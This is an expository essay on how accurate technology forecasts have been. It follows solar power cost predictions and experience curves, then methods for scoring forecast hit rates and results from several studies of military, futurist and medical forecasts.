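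The Harvard Crimson based its headline, *Federal Report Says Solar Electricity Will Be Unimportant Till Next Century*, on the gloomy part of the report. But Ehrenreich told the paper that he was "bullish" on solar cells. The panel had found no scientific barriers to their success, and the government, knowing the panel's conclusions, had raised the research budget by about 25%. Other experts also saw price as the obstacle. A National Academies group considered electricity the least economic use of solar energy at the time, and another National Academies study cited the lack of cheap storage as a further obstacle.

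We can now check these forecasts.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Department of Energy: modules at 50 cents a watt by 1986 | The price reached that level, after inflation, around 2010 |
| Physicists' panel: probably no more than 1% of US electricity in 2000 | About 0.013% |
| Physicists' panel: 30 years or more to maturity | About 0.04% in 2011, after 32 years, and 8.6% in 2025, after 46 |

The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* lists 0.5 billion kilowatt-hours of solar electricity for 2000, out of a total of 3,802.1 billion. Some of the solar electricity came from plants that used the sun's heat rather than solar cells. The table leaves out most rooftop solar, but there was too little of it in 2000 to make much difference. The panel's limit was about 75 times the actual share, so its sceptical forecast was correct by a wide margin.

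Some specialists had been more hopeful. Bruce Chalmers, a retired Harvard metallurgist who had worked on solar cells, told the *Crimson* that experts in the field thought economic solar electricity might arrive by 1985. He admitted that the panel "may well be right" about 2000, but said the government could speed things up by guaranteeing solar manufacturers a market at a fixed price.

Ehrenreich and Martin thought large purchases premature. They feared these would lock the industry into a primitive technology, and they hoped research would find something better. They look less perceptive on this point. Germany guaranteed a price for solar electricity in 2000, other countries adopted similar policies, and the resulting demand paid for huge factories. Nearly all the panels those factories make still use crystalline silicon, the most established technology of 1979. By 2024 Chinese companies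 were selling modules for roughly ten cents a watt, or less than two cents in 1975 dollars, whereas the panel had thought 62 cents would be hard to beat.

### The doubters who stayed too long

After 2000, forecasts of solar power were usually too low rather than too high. Throughout the 2000s and most of the 2010s, the central scenarios in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* showed the world installing solar panels at about the latest year's rate, or not much faster. Actual annual installations grew from around 17 gigawatts in 2010 to around 600 in 2024.

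The agency says that its scenarios show what would follow from governments' existing or stated policies, and are not forecasts. Many governments later adopted stronger policies. This is a fair defence of any one edition, but it is less convincing for the whole series, because the assumption that growth is about to stop should become harder to justify each time it proves wrong.

Cost forecasts had the same problem. Way, Ives, Mealy and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections from energy models of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate gives a total fall of 23%, and the actual rate gives 80%.

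Large solar plants in the United States generated 296 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, according to *Wind and solar generated a record 17% of U.S. electricity in 2025* (Peterson and Francis, 2026). Small installations, mostly on roofs, added 93 billion. EIA puts total generation from large plants of all kinds at about 4,429 billion kilowatt-hours, so solar supplied 8.6% of all electricity once the small systems are included. Ehrenreich and Martin had written that exceeding about 5% by 2000 would be extremely difficult because of storage and other grid problems. The country has now passed that level, helped by cheap batteries and gas plants that can run when the sun is down.

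### Experience curves

A simple rule would have done better than most of the modellers. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Economists call this pattern an experience curve:

cost of the latest unit = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−b)

The number b sets the steepness. Each doubling multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, cost falls by 20% per doubling.

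Suppose the first unit costs $1,000 and the cost has to fall 99.6%, to $4. If it falls 20% each time total output doubles, a unit costs $800 after one doubling and $107 after ten. It reaches $4 after about 25, because 0.8 multiplied by itself 25 times is roughly 0.004. The early doublings are easy, since the first takes only one more unit, but 25 doublings mean making more than 33 million units.

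The price of solar modules fell even further. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a price of $256 a watt in 1956, slightly below Chapin's figure. In 2013 dollars, that is about $1,910. By 2013 the price was 82 cents, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. At that price, Chapin's 5,000 watts would have cost $4,100.

Under another rule, a general version of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of production. The two rules usually agree. If cumulative production doubles every three years and cost falls 20% per doubling, then cost falls about 7% a year, and nobody can tell from the price alone which rule is at work. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms this on past data, where the two rules' forecast errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases.

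The two rules imply different policies. If production itself drives costs down, governments can make a technology cheap by buying it early, as Chalmers wanted. If costs would have fallen anyway, governments can save money by waiting. The price curve alone cannot show which rule is right, because people also buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper.

### Testing the curves on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the time-based rule on historical data. They chose a past year, projected forward the average rate of change over the previous five years, and compared the forecast with what happened. They repeated this for every possible starting year for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

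In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of past changes, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first part comes from the shocks. The second comes from getting the average rate slightly wrong at the start, an error that grows every year. With five years of data, the formula gives 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead. The typical error is the square root of these figures, so it is about nine times as large for the longer forecast. With 16 years of data, the figure for 20 years ahead falls from 100 to 45.

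The actual forecast errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for good and bad years tending to come in runs. There was some sign that costs fell more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though the data were thin. They also report that Nagy and colleagues compared several such rules in 2013 on nearly the same data, and found that the time-based rule and the experience curve performed best, about equally well.

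Farmer and Lafond projected that solar module prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Their trend implies a price of about 27 cents a watt for 2024. The actual price, adjusted for inflation, was roughly 7 or 8 cents. Under their formula, a price that low had only about a one-in-twenty chance, so even the trend underestimated how far prices would fall.

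Meng, Way, Verdolini and Anadon (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, checked expert and model-based forecasts against the costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The experts' ranges missed the real cost much more often than the ranges from models like Farmer and Lafond's. But nearly all the methods, including the models, underestimated progress.

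Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Someone who concluded from solar power that experts are too pessimistic about energy costs would have been badly wrong about nuclear reactors, which became more expensive.

### The curves have survivors of their own

That nuclear example is missing from Farmer and Lafond's test. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, maize and gas pipelines. They say that they were interested in technologies that were improving, and that various tests with data removed did not change the basic results. But they judged improvement from the complete price record, and someone in 1970 trying to forecast the cost of nuclear power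 would not have had the later prices that led them to exclude it.

No statistical test can correct for an earlier filter, which is that a technology enters such a database only if somebody made and sold it for years and somebody else recorded the price. The atomic battery and the cryotron, for example, have no experience curves. The tests therefore show that costs that have been falling tend to keep falling, but not how likely a new product's costs are to start falling in this way. That likelihood is what people want to know when they cite solar power as a model for cultured meat or any other product with few sales.

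In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Evans agrees that past ridicule doesn't predict whether a technology will succeed. He asks instead for a theory of why it will or won't improve. His example of a hopeless case is the Bell Rocket Belt, which flew for 21 seconds and burned almost a litre of fuel each second. A half-hour flight would have needed nearly two tonnes of fuel, more than anyone could carry. He says people could have worked this out in 1962. Other products, such as early pocket computers, had a believable path to success but were 20 years too early.

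Solar cells passed this test in 1979. Silicon was abundant, its ideal efficiency was 29%, and the panel could see no scientific barrier. However, the test gives little indication of timing, and the experience curve helps only partly. If the price falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, cutting it to a twentieth takes between 13 and 14 doublings. That would take 27 years if production doubled every two years, and 40 if it doubled every three. The panel's estimate of "30 years or more", drawn from the history of coal and oil, falls inside that range. But the speed of doubling depended on how much people would pay for solar cells while they were still expensive, and nobody could calculate that in 1979.

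### When the same doubt stops being true

Transistors and solar cells each succeeded first with the buyers who had the worst alternatives, and spread to other uses later. Transistors replaced tubes in hearing aids in the early 1950s, in most new computers by about 1960 and in transatlantic cables in 1970. Solar cells beat batteries on satellites in 1958, became common at remote telephone stations in the 1970s and began to undercut new coal and gas plants in the 2010s.

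A claim such as "solar cells are too expensive" could therefore be false for the navy and true for a household for more than 50 years. Whether such doubts were right also depended on the date. A person who said in 1979 that solar cells would supply hardly any of the country's electricity in the twentieth century was right. By 2010 the price had reached the government's old target, and anyone who then made the same prediction about the next few decades was relying on a doubt that had been sound for most of their life but had just stopped being so.

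## How should the hit rate of technology forecasts be measured?

The physicists who studied solar cells in the 1970s forecast that the cells would supply no more than 1% of US electricity in 2000. This forecast is easy to check because it gives a number and a year. But a few forecasts are still anecdotes, even when they are checked well. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on such anecdotes. Writers list old forecasts that look prescient or ones that failed badly, depending on whether they think long-range forecasting is feasible.

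Measuring a hit rate takes six steps:

1. Choose a sampling frame, a list of forecasts that somebody drew up before anyone knew the outcomes.
2. Keep only the forecasts that name a checkable event and a date.
3. Write the resolution rules, which say what will count as coming true.
4. Have several people apply the rules separately.
5. Compare the result with the score of a simple baseline.
6. Report how uncertain the result is.

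The order matters because someone who already knows the outcomes can easily, even innocently, choose the forecasts or rules that favour one side.

### Choosing the forecasts

Like Chanute's 1894 book on flying machines, a report of expert forecasts from 1964 makes a good sampling frame because it predates the outcomes.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) followed most of these steps for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents from 1964 to 2000, including a RAND survey of experts and a NASA forecast of space technology. Mullins's team publicly registered its plan in advance, discarded one document that only cited other people's forecasts, and extracted 769 forecasts from the other 16. To be kept, a forecast had to have a clear time frame of at least ten years, be old enough to check, have an identifiable method and be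 reasonably specific. Only eight of the 769 failed.

However, the team could check only 435 of the other 761 forecasts, mostly for lack of time or reliable information. About 35% of those 435 came true. The hit rate for all 761 would be 20% if every unchecked forecast had failed and 63% if every one had succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but records of a technology that never appeared may well be harder to find than records of one that did, so the unchecked forecasts could include a higher proportion of failures than the checked ones.

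Mullins removed 12 verified forecasts, all of them failures, from the statistical analysis because their dates were wrong by more than 23 years. This raised the hit rate by only about one percentage point, but it still selected forecasts by their outcomes, which a sampling frame should prevent.

### Deciding what counts as a hit

Muehlhauser gives examples of precise and vague forecasts from Mullins's collection. Anyone with the right statistics can check a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. A 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

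Mullins used a fixed dictionary to handle wording like this.

| Wording in the forecast | How Mullins read it |
|---|---|
| "Soon" | In one to five years |
| "Several" | Four to ten |
| "Significant" | More than 15% |
| "Likely", "probably" | It will happen |
| "Improbable" | It will not happen |
| "May", "could", "perhaps" | Not a forecast, so leave it out |

These readings are debatable, since a forecaster who wrote "likely" may have meant only a 65% chance. But fixed definitions stop graders from reading "soon" generously when a technology arrived and strictly when it didn't.

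The rule for counting a forecast as correct can change the hit rate a good deal. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) graded 81 forecasts from the 1990s, nearly all for 2020. It counted a technology as available if someone in a technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, was selling one or was using one, even experimentally. Graders could also give partial credit.

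- The average credit was 76%.
- If every forecast that was at least half true counts as a hit, the hit rate is 81%.
- If a forecast only has to point to a field where research is active and has advanced, the hit rate is 89%.

The third rule is too generous to be much use, because someone who had promised a working fusion power station by 2020 would probably have passed.

Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats. They counted a statement that a technology might be available by 2020, if research went well, as a prediction that it would be. Mullins would have excluded that forecast because of the word "might".

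Even with written rules, graders disagree. Kott and Perconti had ten senior US Army scientists grade forecasts, and they made 637 judgements. Six graders gave half credit to a forecast about combat aircraft using tilting rotors, and one gave none. Kott and Perconti settled such disagreements by taking the prevailing view, with extra weight for the graders who knew most about the field. This method is sensible, but it reintroduces some discretion into the grading.

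*Assessing Kurzweil* describes a volunteer project to grade 172 statements from a 1999 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Each of the nine graders received the statements in a different random order, so graders who gave up early would not all skip the same ones. Hiding each forecaster's name from the graders would also help, especially when they already have a view about who is usually right.

### Easy forecasts

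A forecaster can get a high hit rate just by making easy forecasts. Muehlhauser's example is a forecast that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years.

A sceptic who says that a technology is "at least ten years" away will be right if it arrives in year 11, in year 200 or never. Optimists get a similar advantage from the phrase "in the coming decades".

Graders can also raise the hit rate by allowing a wide margin. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 about 2000 could therefore come true in any of the seven years from 1997 to 2003. A 30-year forecast had a 19-year window, which made it easier to get right by luck.

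To allow for luck, Mullins calculated how often a random guess would succeed if the event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, and got 21%. The figure would have been 1.6% if the guess had to name the exact year, and 60% if the margin was as long as the forecast itself. A hit rate of 40% would therefore be far better than guessing under the strictest rule, but worse than guessing under the loosest.

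Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, does not find this baseline convincing. One weakness is the 59-year period, which Mullins got by adding the longest forecast in the data (36 years) to the largest error left after removing the 12 outliers (23 years). A longer period would have made the forecasters look better relative to guessing. The calculation also assumes that every event happens within the period, although many technologies never arrive.

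The comparison with the baseline was also flawed. Mullins concluded that every forecasting method was better than guessing because tests found none that was significantly worse, but a method that isn't significantly worse may still be no better. Forecasts based on expert opinion, for example, had a hit rate of 17%, compared with 21% for guessing.

Muehlhauser suggests that a poll of educated non-specialists from the same period, or a straight continuation of the existing trend, would be a more natural baseline. He also praises the design that the psychologist Philip Tetlock used to test political experts. Tetlock gave them a complete set of possible answers, such as that a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so a random guess had a one in three chance of being right.

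### Forecasts that are not yet due

Suppose a researcher collects 100 forecasts that various technologies will arrive by particular dates.

| | Forecasts | Arrived in time | Missed the deadline | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline has passed | 50 | 15 | 35 | 0 |
| Deadline lies ahead | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

The hit rate should include only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, which gives 15 hits out of 50, or 30%. Counting every forecast with a known outcome gives 25 out of 60, or 42%, but this rate is biased upwards because a forecast whose deadline is still ahead can already count as a hit but not yet as a miss.

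Statisticians call this problem censoring, which means that the data end before some of the outcomes are known. Counting the 40 open forecasts as failures would also be a mistake, because it would give a hit rate of 25% even though some of them may still come true.

Censoring makes sceptics look less accurate than they are. If a sceptic had contradicted each of the 100 forecasts, the sceptics would have been right in 35 of the 50 cases whose deadlines have passed, or 70%. Counting every known outcome would lower that to 35 of 60, or 58%.

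In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) names an error that comes from checking forecasts before all their deadlines have passed. Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability that each would happen by its deadline. Even for this forecaster, events seemed to happen more often than predicted when Lehmann checked early. The error disappeared once every deadline had passed.

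Lehmann then looked at Metaculus, a website where people forecast events for reputation points. By August 2024 it had 2,018 yes-or-no questions with known answers, but 35 of them had deadlines after that date. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including these 35 questions, 1.7% of the total, made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent for any given forecast. The shift is small, but a collection of technology forecasts for 2040 or 2050 could contain a far larger share of questions whose deadlines have not passed.

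For some questions the bias is in the opposite direction. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so before then the question could only be resolved as no. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. Under this rule, the researcher with 100 forecasts has to leave out the ten early hits.

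### Using the unfinished cases

Leaving out half the data is wasteful, and survival analysis makes some of it usable. Medical researchers use this method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It divides time into periods and, for each period, counts only the cases researchers could observe.

Suppose companies announced 60 products ten years ago and another 40 five years ago. Within five years of their announcement, 15 of the older products and five of the newer ones had reached the market. Nine more of the older ones reached it in the next five years.

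1. In the first five years, 20 of the 100 products arrived, so 80% were still missing.
2. Of the 45 older products still missing, nine arrived in the next five years, so 80% of those were still missing.
3. The estimated share still missing after ten years is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The other 36% arrive within ten years.

The newer products count only in the first step. Dividing the 29 arrivals by 100 would give 29%, which is too low because the newer products have had only five years to arrive. The method assumes that the newer products will go on to arrive at about the same rate as the older ones did, which would be wrong if companies had started announcing wilder ideas.

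Lehmann points out that survival analysis usually deals with a single population, such as patients, while a set of forecasts may cover unrelated events. Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters at the start for a probability for each year, so that researchers can grade the years that have passed and leave the rest for later.

### Forecasters in a hurry

Open-ended questions can also distort the forecasts themselves. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, argue that people who prefer early rewards have a reason to exaggerate the chance that something will happen soon. They get credit quickly if it does, and may not be penalised for years if it doesn't.

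Hoga and Lehmann tested their explanation on Metaculus questions that had to be settled by August 2024. When forecasters gave a 25% chance to an event with a fixed date, such as an election result, it happened 23.2% of the time. When they gave the same chance to an event that could happen at any time before a deadline, it happened only 17.1% of the time. The gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann adjusted for topic and compared each forecaster's two kinds of forecast. This fits their explanation, although a general habit of expecting too much change would produce a similar gap.

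Impatience leads people to make forecasts that are too high. Counting early hits can partly hide this error, because it makes the same forecasts look too low. A careless count could therefore make over-optimistic forecasters look accurate.

### Why "never" can only lose

An impossibility claim has no deadline, so no amount of waiting can prove it right. If experts declare 100 machines impossible and ten of them exist 50 years later, the experts have been right about the other 90 so far. But only the ten wrong claims are settled, so counting only settled cases gives the experts a hit rate of 0%. The rate would be the same if only one of the machines had appeared.

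The remedy is to turn "never" into probabilities with dates, such as a 1% chance within 25 years and a 3% chance within 50. Some sceptics at least give a date. In a 2000 book, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon forecast that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms in 2020, and Kott and Perconti could grade this like any other forecast. Mullins's data set contains no forecasts that something would not happen before a given date, so its hit rate can't be used to judge sceptics of that kind.

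Many old sceptics gave neither a date nor a probability. A researcher can still choose test dates for their claims, say 25 and 50 years after each one, before looking at what happened. But "not within 25 years" is much easier to get right than "never", so passing the 25-year test doesn't prove that a sceptic who said "never" was right.

Once forecasts have probabilities, researchers can score them with the Brier score:

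score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A sceptic who gives a technology a 5% chance scores 0.0025 if it fails to arrive and 0.9025 if it arrives. Someone who says "never", or 0%, scores either 0 or 1. If five of 100 doubted technologies arrive, a sceptic who gave each a 5% chance averages 0.0475, and one who said "never" to all of them averages 0.05.

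That is a very small penalty for claiming certainty. A logarithmic score is much harsher, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happened.

A questionnaire should also let people answer "later or never", as Hoga and Lehmann's model of timing forecasts does. Sandberg suspected that silent pessimists were missing from the cultured-meat predictions, and this option could help include them because they would not have to name a year.

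### Many forecasts, few technologies

The 15 hits out of 50 in the earlier example give a hit rate of 30%, but luck alone could have shifted it substantially. If the 50 outcomes are independent, a standard 95% interval runs from about 19% to 44%. Collecting more forecasts narrows the interval but does not correct a biased count.

Technology forecasts are rarely independent. If 30 engineers say that people will commute by flying car in 2000, and people don't, all 30 forecasts fail together for the same reasons. The engineers may also have read one another's work. A simple formula allows for this when each technology has the same number of forecasts:

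effective number of forecasts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of forecasts, m is the number about each technology, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two forecasts about the same technology. With 50 forecasts about ten technologies, m is 5. If ρ is 0.8, the 50 forecasts carry as much information as 12 independent ones, and the interval widens to between about 12% and 58%, which is too wide to show whether optimists are usually wrong.

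Forecasts about different technologies can also depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues describe someone who, in September 2024, is forecasting American politics and economics for 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election, so a forecaster who assumes one winner could get a long run of hits from one lucky guess. Similarly, someone who forecast electric cars, delivery drones and home energy storage could be right about all three because batteries improved.

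Kott and Perconti dealt with part of this problem by merging similar forecasts from different writers, which reduced 95 entries to 81. Merging stops one popular idea from being counted several times, but it hides how many people believed it. Another option is to keep every forecast and calculate the uncertainty from the number of separate technologies.

### What a hit rate leaves out

Even a careful count depends on which forecasts were published. Mullins's documents came mostly from governments and international bodies, whose forecasters may have been quite unlike inventors seeking money or engineers complaining to colleagues. The count leaves out doubts that nobody wrote down and doubts about ideas too obscure for an official report.

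A hit rate also leaves out technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti call this a "profound limitation" of their own study, because an army that fails to foresee an important weapon may suffer as much as one that prepares for a weapon that never comes. If nine out of ten forecasts correctly predicted small improvements to the radio, the hit rate would be 90% even if the forecasters missed the internet.

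The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) recommends that decision makers judge a forecast mainly by whether it leads to better decisions. Suppose a rival technology has a 10% chance of arriving and would cost a company $50 million, all of which the company could avoid losing by spending $1 million to prepare. Preparing would save an average of $5 million, so the company should prepare. A flat forecast that the technology will arrive would still be wrong nine times out of ten.

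## How often have optimistic forecasts come true?

When outsiders check optimistic technology forecasts, they usually find that fewer than half came true. But across studies, the overall share that came true ranges from about 5%, for a set of medical promises, to 88%, for a panel's forecasts about health care. Graders have given one futurist, Ray Kurzweil, scores from 7% to 86%. Differences in subject and grading explain much of this spread.

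### Fifty years of American predictions

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), one of the earliest counts, compared predictions Americans made in that period with what had happened since. Less than half had come true or were in the process of doing so. Including those still in process was generous, because even the newest predictions had had 36 years to get under way.

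Wise sorted the predictions into 18 fields. In the median field, 45% came true, according to O'Reilly's textbook extract *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*. The share ranged from 18% of 22 predictions about housing to 78% of 18 predictions about new materials.

Some of this variation is probably luck. If every field had 20 predictions, each with a 45% chance of coming true, luck alone would spread the success rates of 18 fields from about 25% to about 65%. The middle half of the fields would fall between about 37% and 53%, close to the 38% and 51% that Wise found. So housing and new materials probably were unusual, but most of the other fields may have differed only by luck.

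Forecasters' general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to their accuracy, and their knowledge of the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. People were worse at predicting the effects of a technology than at predicting the technology itself.

The textbook's claim that Wise's rates are "much better than chance" is hard to defend. Nobody has a list of everything an American of 1920 might have predicted about housing, so nobody knows how often a random guess would have been right.

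### A hundred "very likely" innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they called "very likely" before the end of the century. The list is a good sampling frame because it was complete 33 years before the deadline.

Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of eight experts grade the list on this scale:

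- 1, "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that has come true
- 2, "Okay": a good prediction that has come true
- 3, "Not Yet": it might still happen
- 4, "Oops": just wrong
- 5, "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average score was 2 or lower. Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business were among the best, while those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives scored worst.

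The scale mixes up whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was. Suppose one judge says "Bingo", four say "Okay" and three say "Not Yet". The average is 2.25, so the forecast fails, even though five of the eight judges think it came true. If two of the "Okay" judges had been more impressed and said "Bingo", the average would be 2 and the forecast would pass.

Mullins and her team got a similar result, though, when they extracted their own set of forecasts from the same book. Of the 32 they checked against a time limit, 12 (38%) had come true.

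Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. The meaning of this is unclear, because they also wrote that they were not trying to predict "any particular aspect" of the future. Muehlhauser inferred their confidence from their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought everything on the first list was likelier than this, they must have given each of those hundred innovations a chance above 83%. On that reading, they expected at least 83 of the hundred forecasts to come true, and about 45 did.

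Albright divided the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computing and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50% in any other field.

### Do distant forecasts fail more often?

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts with longer horizons were less accurate. The research grew out of a project for the US Defense Department that examined 300 technology forecasts. Kott and Perconti quote figures showing that about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those for 11 years or more.

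The drop is larger than it looks, because a forecast counted as correct even if the event missed its predicted date by up to 30% of the forecast's length, which allowed distant forecasts to be off by more years.

Five years later, though, Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, found no drop. She applied the same 30% rule to forecasts looking ten or more years ahead, about technology and other subjects.

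| Horizon | Forecasts checked | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% |
| 11 to 20 years | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% |

In one study, 47 of 128 long-range technology forecasts came true, or 37%. In the other, which used the same rule and some of the same people, 14% did. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the two studies collected different kinds of forecast.

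Success rates varied a lot between documents. In one NASA report, 19 of the 28 checkable forecasts came true. In a 1964 RAND survey of experts, only 11 of 61 did. NASA had extended existing trends, and Mullins concluded that this works better than asking experts. But nearly all the expert forecasts in her collection came from that single survey, so their results may reflect RAND's questions in 1964 more than experts' forecasting ability.

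Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, but the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, even if the date was wrong. They concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

These two studies also counted a forecast as a miss if the event happened well before its predicted date, so not every miss was due to over-optimism. One forecast in the RAND survey was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. (Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood this forecast.) In both studies, forecasters dated events too late about as often as too early. But this comparison leaves out events that still haven't happened, because they have no date to compare with the forecast.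 The forecasts of those events were the most over-optimistic.

### Why the military forecasts scored higher

The 81 military forecasts for 2020 in Kott and Perconti's study earned an average credit of 76%, about twice the rate for Mullins's technology forecasts. Several features of the grading raised that score, though the forecasters may also have been good.

Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as a hit if a system had been tested, even if no army had bought it. They chose this rule because armies often wait for a war before they buy new weapons, and they wanted to judge the technology separately from politics. The rule is reasonable for a research manager, but it is a much easier test to pass than widespread use.

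Forecasts also counted as correct if the technology arrived early. The defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, for example, forecast that a tank would have laser-guided munitions. Soviet tanks had been able to fire laser-guided missiles from their main guns since the 1980s, so under this rule his forecast had already come true when he made it.

However, Kott and Perconti published their results in 2018, two years before the deadline. Some forecasts they counted as failures may have come true in those two years, so by their own rule, 76% could be slightly too low.

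The mix of subjects also raised the overall average, because nearly half of the 81 forecasts were about sensors, communications and other ways of handling information. These averaged 87%, while forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 65%. Sensing scored 95%, and weapons that fire at visible targets, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored 50%.

Kott and Perconti point out that their figure is similar to the 72% in a study of mental health care, where 13 of 18 forecasts made in 1981 were right 30 years later. But half of those 18 were forecasts that something would not happen, so the study does not test optimism alone.

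### Breakthroughs measured by their sales

MIT's magazine *Technology Review* publishes a list of ten technologies it expects to have a "profound impact" on the economy and everyday life. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) started with the 40 technologies listed in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005, left out seven whose names were too vague, and looked up how much each of the others was selling by about 2015.

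Four of the other 33, or 12%, had annual sales above $10 billion, and 12, or 36%, had sales above $1 billion. Both thresholds are defensible readings of "profound impact", but the lower one triples the hit rate.

The results also depend on how each technology is defined and when it is graded. Data mining was the biggest success, at more than $100 billion, but Funk measured it by the market for "big data", a broader category. Natural language processing, which the magazine chose in 2001, had sales of only $1 billion to $5 billion in Funk's count. Language models have since turned it into a huge business, so it would now be one of the magazine's best choices.

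Funk also listed eight technologies that the magazine missed, including smartphones, with sales of $400 billion, and cloud computing, with $175 billion. He picked them from the business press because they had succeeded, so they can't show what share of successful technologies the magazine foresaw. But even if all 40 of the magazine's choices had succeeded, its list would have left out the smartphone, the most important consumer product of the period.

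The studies so far compare like this:

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Various | True, or becoming true, by 1976 | Under 50% |
| Albright | Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 | Average score of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts | Up to 10 | Within 30% of the horizon, early or late | About 38% |
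| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts | 11 or more | Same | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts | 10 or more | Same | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts | 20 to 30 | Tested, on sale or in use anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |
| Funk | 33 "breakthroughs" | 10 to 14 | Sales above $10 billion | 12% |

### Promises in medicine

Medical promises are easier to follow than most, because journals date their articles and regulators record which treatments they approve. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) found 101 articles published in six leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They checked what had come of each promise by October 2002.

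| Stage | Number that reached it |
|---|---|
| Article promising a medical use | 101 |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one favourable randomised trial | 19 |
| Licence for clinical use | 5 |
| Extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 |

So about 5% of the promises led to a licensed treatment. If the articles are a fair sample of such promises, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%, allowing for sampling error.

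Most of the 101 promises failed at the first step. Nobody had published a randomised trial for 74 of them, so it was still unclear whether those ideas worked in patients. Some will have failed in animals or early human studies, and others may have lacked a sponsor. When an article had an author who worked for a company, clinical testing came about eight times as fast. Companies may have supplied money that other ideas lacked, or been good at choosing ideas that would have worked anyway.

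The scientists called their findings promising, and few would have said that a treatment was certain to follow. A scientist who thought an idea had a one-in-ten chance of curing a disease could honestly call it very promising, so it would be unfair to say that 95% of these scientists were wrong. The 5% figure is more useful as a base rate for readers of such an article who wonder whether to expect a treatment.

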